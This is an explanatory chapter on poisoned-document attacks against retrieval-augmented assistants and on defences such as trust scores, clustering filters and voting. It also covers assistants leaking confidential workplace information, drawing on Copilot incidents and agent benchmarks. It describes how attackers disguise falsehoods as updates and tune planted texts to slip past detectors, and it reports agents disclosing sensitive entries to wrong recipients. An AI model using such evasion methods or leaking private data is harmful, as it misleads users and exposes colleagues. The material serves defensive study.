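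Scores can also come from people who review documents after the fact. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, describe a filter that turns such verdicts into a multiplier κ on the odds that a source's next document is poisoned. It blocks the document if its estimated probability of being poisoned reaches:

τ = 1 / (1 + ρκ)

Here ρ is how many times worse it is to admit a poisoned document than to block a clean one. A new source starts with κ = 1, so with ρ = 10 the filter blocks a document from it when the estimated risk of poisoning reaches 9%. The multiplier κ can fall to 0.25 for a source with a good record, which raises the threshold to 29%, or rise to 20 for one with a bad record, which lowers it to 0.5%.

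These limits cap the advantage of a good reputation. But a document with an estimated 20% risk would still pass if it came from a source with the best possible record, but not from a new one. An attacker may therefore take over a trusted source, or give the reviewers false evidence so that the filter starts blocking honest sources.

The design also depends on a login system that ties each source to a real identity. Otherwise, someone with a κ of 20 can open a new account and start again at 1. Kumar and Sahaym don't offer their trust results as evidence that the filter detects poison, because the source label alone perfectly separated poisoned from clean documents in their test data.

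### Ranking by source

Once a system has reliability scores, it can use them to choose which documents the model reads. A simple method multiplies each document's relevance by its source's reliability. Suppose HR has a reliability of 0.95 and an unknown author has 0.5. Policy A then scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, while page X drops from 0.96 to 0.48, so the true policy ranks first. But if the attacker can post page X from HR's own account, the page scores 0.91 and ranks first again.

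RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops when it has found four with a relevant answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this reduced the amount of text processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Taking the four most reliable sources without checking their relevance gave 68.9% accuracy. The relevance check matters because even a source with an excellent record may have nothing on the question.

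### What to do when sources disagree

After ranking, the model may still receive documents that contradict each other. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the right response depends on why the documents disagree. They collected 458 questions, with an average of about nine web search results each, and had annotators sort the questions into five groups.

| Why the search results differ | What the answer should do | Questions |
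|---|---|---|
| They don't differ in substance | Answer directly | 161 |
| Each covers a different part or meaning of the question | Combine them | 115 |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | Present the views neutrally | 115 |
| Some are out of date | Use the latest information | 62 |
| Some are false or misleading | Ignore the unreliable ones | 5 |

With an ordinary prompt, the models responded in the right way 59% to 68% of the time. When Cattan and colleagues told them the correct type of conflict, this rose to 88% to 91%. A real system has to identify the type itself, which the best model did correctly for only 65% of questions. Having the models predict the type first still improved their responses by nine points on average.

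Conflicting opinions caused the most trouble. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode handled them properly 36% of the time. It often gave only one side or leaned heavily towards it. When the model first predicted the type of conflict, the rate rose to 73%.

These results provide little evidence about deliberate poisoning, because only five of the questions involved false information. One was about the release date of a season of *Prison Break*, for which a website had apparently given the date of the last episode instead of the first.

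An attacker can also exploit the rules by disguising one type of conflict as another. CorruptRAG presents a falsehood as an update, so a model that follows the rule for outdated information will choose the false answer. An attacker who fills the results with false pages can make a settled fact look like a matter of opinion, and the model may then give both sides equal space. The system should therefore take dates and authors from the provenance record rather than from the document's own text.

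The system could also tell the user about the conflict. For parental leave, the assistant could show both notice periods, each with its author, date and a link, and suggest asking HR. A similar display foiled the first attempt in the ConfusedPilot test. Showing the conflict is less useful against attackers who only want to keep a question unanswered, because they can create a conflict whenever they like. Users who see many false alarms may also stop reading them.

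### Incumbents and stolen reputations

Ranking by authority favours sources that are already established. A new website has no track record, and a small one has fewer followers than a national newspaper, even when only the small site sent a reporter to cover the story. Schuster and colleagues think trusting institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people may be more credible than official bodies about how they are treated. A system that always ranks government sources first would do badly on questions about a government's misconduct.

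Einarsson and colleagues object that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body. They suggest letting readers limit a question to certain kinds of source, or having an independent group label sources.

These objections are much stronger on the open web than inside a company, where HR does decide the notice period. On the open web, a neutral starting score for new sources and separate scores for each subject would reduce the advantage of established sources without removing it. A health agency's record on vaccines, for example, is little help in judging its account of its own budget.

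The other objection is that an attacker who takes over a trusted account inherits its reputation. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores would lag behind a sudden change, such as a hacked account, because the system updates them only periodically. More frequent updates would help against an account that starts publishing many falsehoods, but a single altered page would barely change the account's average.

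An operator can protect important answers by checking each change as a new claim, whatever the source's record. He recommends indexing documents, including official amendments, only after they pass through an authenticated and logged admission process, and keeping human checks for values that affect safety. For the leave policy, a second person in HR could confirm any new notice period before the assistant uses it. They have to check it against the original decision, because confirming it from the edited page adds no independent evidence. The drawback is that the assistant will keep giving the old notice period until they approve the new one.

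## Which defences against poisoned documents work?

A second person in HR can confirm a new notice period before the assistant uses it, but nobody can check every document in a large knowledge base this way. Most published defences therefore inspect text automatically, usually after the retriever has picked its documents and before the model answers. Some look for features that distinguish planted text from legitimate text, such as odd wording or a close resemblance to other retrieved documents. Others leave the planted text in place and try to limit its influence on the answer.

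### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A detector usually gives each document a suspicion score, and the system removes documents that score above a threshold. The threshold the operator uses is the detector's operating point. It determines the miss rate, which is the share of poisoned documents that get through, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean documents wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false positives.

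Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector can rank documents perfectly and still lead to wrong decisions if its threshold is badly set. Suppose it gives the false page X a score of 0.6, the true policy A 0.3 and the canteen menu 0.1. Its AUROC is 1 because X outranks both clean documents. The system removes only X at a threshold of 0.5, but keeps all three documents at 0.7.

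### Odd wording and exact copies

A perplexity filter removes text with unexpected wording, so it relies on attackers writing unnaturally. But PoisonedRAG's passages and WARP's planted comments both read naturally. PoisonedRAG tested perplexity filtering against its own attack, and any threshold that caught most planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones.

Three other simple defences failed to stop the attack. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect, because a language model had worded each planted text differently. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. When the system retrieved 50 texts instead of five, only about a tenth of them were planted, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA targets.

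### Documents that are too alike

Texts planted for the same question tend to resemble each other, even when no two are identical. *TrustRAG* (2025) uses this similarity in its first stage. It sorts the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and removes a group that is suspiciously dense.

A single planted document has no near-copies, so the first stage is supposed to leave it in place. In the second stage, the model weighs the remaining documents against what it learned in training. This can expose a false claim about a public fact, but not one about the notice period for parental leave, which the model never learned.

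The first stage also relies on honest documents differing from each other more than planted ones do. This may not hold at a company that keeps the same policy in a handbook, a wiki and an induction pack, even if no attacker has planted anything.

### Contradictions between documents

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) compares what the documents claim:

1. The model answers the question from each retrieved document separately.
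2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability above 50%, the two documents count as incompatible.
3. The system looks for the largest set of documents with no incompatible pair, and favours higher-ranked documents.
4. The model writes the final answer from that set.

This defence works if the honest documents outnumber the planted ones or rank above them. In the parental-leave example, page X and policy A contradict each other, so the system can keep only one of them. X ranks first, so the preference for higher-ranked documents favours the false page. That preference makes more sense in a web search whose ranking reflects the reliability of the sites.

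Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented the contradiction check and tested it on sets of ten retrieved documents, with five planted texts per target question. It missed 79% to 100% of the planted texts and removed 19% to 53% of the clean ones. The planted texts agreed with each other, so they could easily form the largest consistent set.

### Voting and its guarantee

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which also has the model answer from separate groups of documents, often one document per group, and then combines the answers. One version collects the answers' keywords, drops the rare ones and has the model write the final answer from the rest. Counting votes wouldn't be enough, because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha".

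A planted document can influence only the answer from its own group. This makes it possible to certify a minimum answer quality for a particular question and set of retrieved documents. The guarantee holds as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of those documents, whatever they contain, so it also covers new kinds of attack. It doesn't ensure that the attacker stays within the limit or that the honest documents are right.

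A simple majority vote shows where such a guarantee ends. Suppose the system retrieves five documents about parental leave. Four give the true notice period and one gives none. In the worst case, each planted document pushes out a document that gave the true answer:

| Planted documents | Votes for the true answer | Votes for the false answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | True answer wins |
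| 1 | 3 | 1 | True answer wins |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie, so no guarantee |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | False answer wins |

Each planted document can reduce the true answer's lead by two votes. With p planted documents, the true answer is therefore safe only if:

2p < votes for the true answer − votes for the false answer

On the original Natural Questions, the retriever usually found only one text supporting the correct answer, and one planted document would be enough to erase a one-vote lead. A guarantee based on that lead would fall far short of covering the five texts that PoisonedRAG usually plants.

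Combining answers can also introduce errors. In one comparison in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), keyword aggregation kept the attacker's false answer out of 15 responses, but 15 others contained it only when the defence was on, so the attack success rate did not change. Counting only the 15 prevented cases would have made the defence look useful.

### Inspecting the model and tracing bad answers

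Other methods look at how the documents affect the model. RevPRAG uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it produces an answer, to recognise answers based on poisoned text. It relies on future attacks leaving the same traces as the examples used to build the detector. It also needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial models rented over the internet don't provide. Kumar and Sahaym list RevPRAG in their survey of defence papers among those that report both detection and false-positive rates. However, they found no public code, so they couldn't establish whether its planted texts contained the exact target question.

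Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, remove one document at a time and have the model answer again. Their filter calculates a score for each document:

score = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × reduction in uncertainty

The second term counts only if removing the document makes the model more certain. The filter drops the document with the highest score. With five retrieved documents, the filter requires six runs of the model before the final answer.

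The filter reduced the measured attack success rate to zero on Natural Questions, but the attacks were fairly weak. With 10% of the data poisoned, retraining the retriever had cut the success rate to 7.2% without the filter. Kumar and colleagues name a test against PoisonedRAG as the most important next step. Several planted texts that support the same false answer could be a problem, because removing one leaves the others in place. Removing a genuine document can also change the answer. If policy A is the only document with a notice period, removing it would probably change the answer more than removing any other document.

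Tracing starts after someone reports a wrong answer. Systems such as RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search the retrieved texts for the ones that caused it, so that the operator can delete them. Because these systems check only reported answers, they can work more slowly and carefully, but they don't protect the first people who receive a wrong answer. Tracing also depends on someone noticing the error, which is unlikely if the answer gives a wrong but plausible notice period.

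RAGOrigin's evaluation covers 15 attacks. Kumar and Sahaym checked its released PoisonedRAG data and found the exact target question in all 500 planted texts and in none of the 9,500 clean ones. A simple text search for the question could have separated the two groups, so success on this data doesn't show that a method can trace planted texts that lack the exact question.

### Seven defences on one benchmark

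RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 13 attacks described earlier, also tested seven defences. Four were the perplexity filter, paraphrasing, TrustRAG and RobustRAG. The fifth was a filter that flags unusually long embeddings. The sixth, InstructRAG, tells the model to explain how its answer follows from the documents and to rely on its own knowledge if they seem unhelpful. The seventh, AstuteRAG, has the model write down what it already knows and merge this with the documents.

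The table shows results on the original Natural Questions. Without an attack or a defence, the system correctly answered 82% of the questions chosen as targets for false answers.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG-AK success | Correct answers under CorruptRAG-AK | Success of model-written jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 4% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 83% | 4% | 97% |
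| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 4% | 88% |
| Embedding-length filter | 61% | 89% | 4% | 87% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 37% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 23% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 46% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 70% | 1% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped nearly all of these refusals, presumably because the model could fall back on its own knowledge, but they did much less against false answers. TrustRAG also stopped nearly all the refusals and was by far the best against false answers. Its accuracy was 70%, even though almost all the retrieved texts in this test were planted. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on PoisonedRAG's texts, its first stage removed every retrieved document for 84 of 100 questions. The model must then have answered largely from memory, which would give nothing useful to an employee asking about their company's parental leave.

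The benchmark also shows that defences can lower accuracy when there is no poison to remove. On the original datasets, the retriever found none of Phantom's planted texts, so the model read only clean documents. Accuracy on Natural Questions was 99% without a defence, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. Across the five original datasets, TrustRAG removed between 26% and 50% of the clean documents in this test.

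TrustRAG did even worse when Zhang and colleagues added correct texts to the knowledge base. With five extra texts per question on Natural Questions, it removed 94% of the clean documents during the PoisonedRAG attack. With 30 extra texts per question on SQuAD, another question set, TrustRAG's accuracy was 48% to 56% across the 13 attacks, below the undefended system's 60% to 100%.

One model wrote all the extra texts, and each opened with the target question, so they were unusually alike. Ordinary documents would probably trigger fewer false alarms. Still, an operator who adds correct texts to resist poisoning and then installs a clustering filter may lose the benefit of the added texts.

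### GuardRAG's answer to false alarms

In October 2026, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, proposed a more selective form of clustering. GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five and drops near-duplicates. It then groups the remaining embeddings, using a distance limit that it recalculates for every question. Only a group of at least three documents can count as suspicious. Each such group gets a score:

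suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) × compactness

The system removes the group with the highest score. It doesn't need extra calls to a language model, and it doesn't ask the model to judge the documents from memory.

With five planted texts per question, the two versions of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 1% to 16% of targets, averaged over six models. On HotpotQA with three planted texts, GuardRAG cut the success rate against Llama-2-13B from 74% to 3%. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG did worse in the same comparison, especially with more planted texts. Against GPT-4o, attack success with ReliabilityRAG rose from 14–20% with three planted texts to 37–46% with five, as expected for a defence that relies on honest documents.

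GuardRAG's minimum group size of three keeps it from removing smaller groups of honest documents, but it also lets through attacks that plant only one document, such as CorruptRAG and AuthChain. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes unreliable when the retriever finds few planted documents.

GuardRAG can also remove correct passages because they agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages to a clean system, GuardRAG removed 36% of the clean passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In one of their examples, a user asks which county the town of Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. GuardRAG grouped five false passages with four true ones and removed all nine. The only passage left was an irrelevant apartment listing, but the model still gave the right county, presumably because it had learned the answer in training.

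### How easy tests make filters look good

Kumar and Sahaym's *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, also from October 2026, argues that many detectors recognise how researchers build their test poison rather than anything an attacker has to do. PoisonedRAG puts the exact target question in front of every false passage, so a detector can score well by looking for that question, but an attacker can reword it or leave it out.

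One survey covered 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight used poisoned documents that contained the exact question. Five used poisoned documents with another giveaway, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times or an unusual length. Two others used poisoned documents that didn't contain the question, and one of these didn't use text in the style of the PoisonedRAG attack at all. The remaining six gave too little detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used, so readers can't tell how many clean documents those defences removed.

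For their main test, Kumar and Sahaym took PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages and deleted only the question from the front of each. The retriever still found 93% of the passages for their target questions. Kumar and Sahaym then ran a filter by Cheng and colleagues, which is also called RAGuard but is unrelated to the RAGuard that removes documents one at a time. This filter compares how predictable the two halves of a passage are and measures how closely the passage resembles the question.

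| Planted passages | Filter's AUROC | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question in front | 0.953 | 0.191 | 0.065 |
| Without it | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.061 |

The share of planted passages the filter missed rose from about one in five to about three in four. For comparison, Kumar and Sahaym built a detector that does little more than search for the question's exact words. It caught every planted passage that contained the question and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean documents, better than the published filter on both measures, but it missed 88% of planted passages when the question was absent.

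TrustRAG's first stage relies on a different sign of poisoning: similar texts form a cluster, even without the question in front. When all five planted texts were among the ten documents it checked, its released code removed 99.6% of them with the question and 98.0% without it. In an ordinary search, however, removing the question reduced the average number of planted texts in the top five from 4.8 to 2.4, and TrustRAG then removed only 85% of those retrieved.

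Length can also reveal a planted text. In a medical collection, the planted texts were much shorter than the genuine abstracts. When Kumar and Sahaym padded them to a normal length with shuffled words, TrustRAG's miss rate rose from zero to 83%. Their own trained detector's miss rate rose from zero to 99%, although the detector's AUROC was still 0.953.

In that case, an operator could make the detector partly useful again by changing the threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would miss 32% of the poison instead of 99%. When the researchers removed both the question and the difference in length, the AUROC fell to 0.503, which is no better than guessing, so changing the threshold would not help. However, the retriever then found only 18% of the planted texts, so the change also removed most of the attack's effect.

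The study has considerable limits. Except in the runs of other teams' released code, each detection test used only 40 questions, the same retriever and a knowledge base of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, about a hundredth the size of the usual Natural Questions collection. Kumar and Sahaym wrote most of the poison from templates. They re-implemented seven published defences and ran only two of those in their released form as well. Because of an error in one re-implementation, they reported in an earlier draft that it blocked most clean documents. Their method of predicting which tests are too easy pointed the wrong way for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. They also didn't test whether a detector can distinguish poison from a genuine correction, which matters most for attacks such as CorruptRAG.

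None of this undermines the main comparison, which used the original attackers' text and changed only one variable. But the 0.763 miss rate is for one re-implemented filter on one collection, and other filters may do better or worse.

### When poison is rare

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but a system usually retrieves several documents for each question. If it retrieves ten clean documents and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one is:

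1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

So about 40% of ordinary questions would lose a clean document. This is often harmless because another document contains the same information. But if the lost document is the only copy of the leave policy, the assistant can't answer questions about leave.

Rarity also affects how far an operator can trust a flag. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average, a scan of 10,000 documents produces 0.95 correct flags and 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false ones:

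share of flags that are correct = 0.95 / (0.95 + 499.95) ≈ 0.2%

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag would need almost 17 hours to find one poisoned document. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the flags to be correct.

Detectors look much better in published tests because a far larger share of the documents is poisoned. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, between 9% and 75% of the retrieved documents were poisoned, depending on the setup. If half the documents are poisoned, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct. That figure is realistic for a question under heavy attack, but an operator doesn't know which questions those are and has to run the detector on all of them.

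Flags are more useful for deciding which documents to review first than for deleting text automatically. An operator could rank new documents by their suspicion score and provenance, then send the most suspicious to a reviewer. Because few documents are poisoned, this makes more sense than removing flagged text from every answer, though it doesn't help anyone a document has already misled.

### Attackers who know the defence

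Many tests assume an attacker who doesn't know what protects the system. Zhurekbay and colleagues, for example, tested their one-document attack DenialRAG against five defences, including TrustRAG and RobustRAG, without adapting it to any of them. But real attackers can read the same papers as the operator. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence that an attacker could evade after reading its specification. It also cites two studies from other areas of machine learning in which researchers designed attacks for each defence, breaking ten detection methods in one study and 13 defences in the other.

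Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own detector by editing planted texts and checking after each change whether the detector flagged them. With up to 500 checks per document, 97.7% of the texts got past it. They didn't design similar attacks for the other defences.

Jiao and colleagues tried to defeat GuardRAG in two ways. They first wrote the five planted texts as two groups with different content, but GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. This was a weak test, because GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, so the two groups must usually have ended up in the same cluster. In a stronger test, the attacker wrote 15 texts and used feedback from the defence to choose the five that clustered least. The attack then succeeded on 23% of targets, compared with 77% without GuardRAG, and the system answered 64% of the questions correctly. GuardRAG therefore keeps some of its value against an informed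 attacker who plants five texts, although the same attacker could do better by planting only one.

RobustRAG is in a stronger position because its certificate doesn't depend on secrecy. An attacker who knows exactly how it counts the answers still has to control enough of the retrieved documents. ReliabilityRAG also comes with a proof of robustness, but likewise needs the honest documents to prevail. The price is extra work for every question, including the vast majority that nobody is attacking. Jiao and colleagues measured it on two consumer graphics cards:

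| Defence | Seconds per question | Model tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG | 1.6 | 1,466 |
| GuardRAG | 7.7 | 408 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11.3 | 1,979 |
| RobustRAG | 12.0 | 1,476 |

RobustRAG lost 15 points of accuracy on clean documents in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. On top of that loss, a 12-second delay is hard to justify for a general office assistant. It may be acceptable for a smaller set of high-stakes questions if several independent documents answer each one.

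The leave policy doesn't meet that condition. If the knowledge base contains one true page and one well-written false page, voting produces a tie, clustering finds no group, and both pages pass a perplexity filter. Nothing in the wording shows which page HR approved, so the operator has to control who can change the policy and record who changes it.

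## Why do assistants disclose sensitive documents when nobody is attacking?

Controlling who can change the leave policy does nothing to protect the manager's note B, which is genuine, accurate and private. In the parental-leave example, B reached the model because the retriever ignored who was asking. Commercial assistants usually do check permissions, but they can still disclose the note in three ways:

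- **The permissions are too wide.** The manager saved the note in a folder that the whole company can open.
- **A control fails.** The manager marked the note as confidential, and the company has a rule that keeps confidential files away from the assistant, but the software doesn't apply it.
- **The assistant tells the wrong person.** The manager asks the assistant to email the team about holiday cover, and the email explains why the colleague will be away.

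### Files that everyone could already open

The Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

The sketch is fiction but consistent with how the product works. Microsoft states that Copilot runs each prompt with the user's own permissions, so it shows people only what they could already open. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for organisations that deploy Copilot. In Brenda's case, Copilot would have applied the permissions correctly, and the mistake would have been saving the plan where she could open it.

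In *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, Minasyan (2025) attributes most oversharing inside companies to configuration problems rather than malice. Some sites are open to the whole organisation, and some sharing links include everyone by default. A folder's permissions may not match those of the site that contains it. People also share files with a built-in group called "everyone except external users", which sounds restrictive but covers every employee.

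These settings did less harm when people had to search for files themselves. Brenda would have had to suspect that a plan existed, work out which site held it and open one document after another. At half a minute per file, checking 20,000 files would take about 167 hours. A keyword search is faster, but she would have to guess the right words. An assistant that searches by meaning can retrieve the plan in response to a question about goals, even if the plan never uses the word "goals" and the person asking isn't looking for it.

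Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John that companies built their permission systems assuming that friction would deter curious people. AI agents don't get tired or frustrated, so friction doesn't stop them. Bargury also said that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. The article gives no figures or company names to support this claim, and Zenity sells software for policing such agents.

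Microsoft recommends that administrators clean up permissions in roughly this order:

1. Make new sharing links open only to named people by default, and hide the "everyone except external users" group from the sharing menu.
2. Make sure every site has an owner who can judge who needs its contents.
3. Archive unused sites, which removes them from Copilot's reach.
4. Run a report on how many people can open content on each site, and ask owners to review the sites that look overshared.
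5. Restrict risky sites until the review is finished.

There are two ways to carry out the last step. Restricted Access Control limits a site to a chosen group, even if other people have permission to open it. Restricted Content Discovery hides the site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing its permissions, so employees can still open its files directly. Copilot can still find files that they own or recently used. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that the change can take more than a week to reach Copilot if a site has over 500,000 items. Hiding too many sites also leaves Copilot with less material, which can make its answers inaccurate or incomplete.

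Microsoft also offers a weekly scan for oversharing, but Minasyan notes that it covers only the 100 most active sites by default. An old restructuring plan may well be on a less active site, so administrators need to scan those too.

### The Copilot Chat fault of early 2026

A company can stop Copilot from processing some documents even when the user has permission to open them. Someone attaches a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a file or email, and a data loss prevention policy stops Copilot from processing items with that label. Microsoft (2025) extended this control to emails in a June 2025 preview and planned a general release for August.

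On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite their labels. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft issued a service advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected.

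The Office365ITPros article reports a test of the control, run after the fix with a labelled message about a fictitious Project Bunny. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. So even when the control works, Copilot's reply can reveal that a document exists. Excluded items can also still appear among an answer's citations, and Brenda could learn a good deal from the title of a restructuring plan.

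*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, published by ITPro, quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." Microsoft said the users had written the affected emails themselves. Its notice appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. The NHS told the BBC that the emails' contents stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed, according to a copy of the report carried by Ada Derana.

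Microsoft's reply is plausible, because people can normally read their own sent emails and drafts. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot presumably read whole threads, including messages from other people, but the user would have had access to those too. However, the reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because companies had set up the control to stop Copilot processing these emails at all, even for authorised readers. A user might also paste a summary into another document without realising it came from a confidential email.

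Office365ITPros considers the exposure of drafts less important because their authors haven't shared them with anyone. It also points out that Sent Items was an obvious folder to test, since confidential messages end up there. A labelled test message in each folder would probably have revealed the fault.

Even when the label-based control works properly, it has gaps. According to Microsoft's documentation, it doesn't cover emails sent before 1 January 2025, calendar invitations or the contents of files that users upload with a prompt. Changes to a policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

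### The right reader and the wrong recipient

Permissions determine who can open a document, but not what that person may pass on. The manager can read note B and may share it with HR, but shouldn't share it with the whole team. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that privacy is kept when information flows follow the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. The theory describes each flow by five features:

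| Feature | Email to HR | Email to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The colleague | The colleague |
| Sender | The manager | The manager |
| Recipient | HR | The team |
| Type of information | Reason for absence | Reason for absence |
| Condition of sharing | In confidence, to arrange leave | In confidence, to arrange leave |

The two emails differ only in their recipient, but only the first is appropriate. A label on the note can't capture this, because whether a sentence is suitable depends on who reads it.

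Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, tested whether AI agents can make this distinction at work. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, created 125 tasks in which an agent searches a user's emails, chats and meeting notes and then sends something to another person. The recipient might be a superior, a subordinate, a colleague or someone outside the company. Each task normally had four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the agent should have withheld. The researchers scored the agents on three measures:

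- leakage = sensitive entries disclosed / all sensitive entries
- violation = 1 if the agent disclosed any sensitive entry, otherwise 0
- conveyance = essential entries disclosed / all essential entries

Suppose the manager's email includes one of four sensitive entries and three of four essential ones. Leakage is 25%, conveyance is 75%, and the email counts as a violation. If a second email includes all four essential entries and no sensitive ones, average leakage across the two emails is 12.5%, average conveyance is 87.5%, and the violation rate is 50%.

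The table shows the results for all nine models.

| Model | Leakage | Violations | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
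| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

When Grok-3 leaked anything, it disclosed an average of 52% of the sensitive entries, or about two out of four. For GPT-5, the average was 40%. These averages are leakage divided by the violation rate.

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Across the study, agents that conveyed more of the essential information tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.40. This doesn't mean that a useful agent has to leak. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 32B conveyed almost the same share of essential information, but Qwen leaked two and a half times as much.

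Agents leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally leaked less to outsiders. This suggests that they can roughly distinguish insiders from outsiders but have trouble judging what a particular colleague should know. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 both conveyed and leaked more information. Fu and colleagues suggest that smaller models sometimes kept sensitive details private only because they missed them in long documents. Making GPT-5 reason for longer helped only slightly.

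The way users phrase a request also affects disclosure. When users listed relevant sources without checking them for sensitive material, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled, and it conveyed less of the essential information. A manager could easily cause this by telling an assistant to use all the notes on the team.

The figures come from synthetic tasks. GPT-5.2 generated the material and scored the agents' messages. Its scores agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between models may reflect scoring errors.

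### What newer models do

The newest model in CI-Work's main comparison was GPT-5, which later models have replaced. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 newer agents on AgentCIBench, a benchmark of 117 scenarios involving personal apps such as calendars, messages and to-do lists. The agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half.

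These rates are not comparable with CI-Work's leakage figures. AgentCIBench counts a leak if the output contains any prohibited item, which CI-Work would call a violation. AgentCIBench also gives credit for usefulness, which it calls utility, only if the agent includes every essential item. Under AgentCIBench, the manager's email with one sensitive entry and three of four essential ones would count as a leak with no utility.

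Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that caused other agents to leak, so the average overstates how often leaks occur in ordinary use. They recommend using the results only to compare agents:

| Agent | Utility | Leakage | Refusals | Leakage when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

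The last column is the leakage rate divided by the share of tasks the agent attempted. For GPT-5.4, this is 0.188 / (1 − 0.419), or about 32%. GPT-5.4's overall rate was low partly because it refused tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 attempted nearly all of them and usually selected suitable information.

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse when it had to operate the apps itself. It leaked in six of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output. In one run, the user asked it to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent all 12, including entries about a vet and a plumber, and the benchmark counted this as a serious leak. But none of the items had been ticked off, so it did what the user literally asked, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this was a privacy failure.

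*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested even newer models on company tasks such as approving payments and sharing customer records. When company records forbade an action, GPT 6 Astra avoided it in 99.1% of runs, Gemini 4 in 98.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 96.3%. The weakest of the 12 models avoided it in 62.7%. These results suggest that the best models now follow recorded rules well. CI-Work mostly tested unwritten norms, so we can't compare the two studies to measure how much models have improved at judging what a colleague should know.

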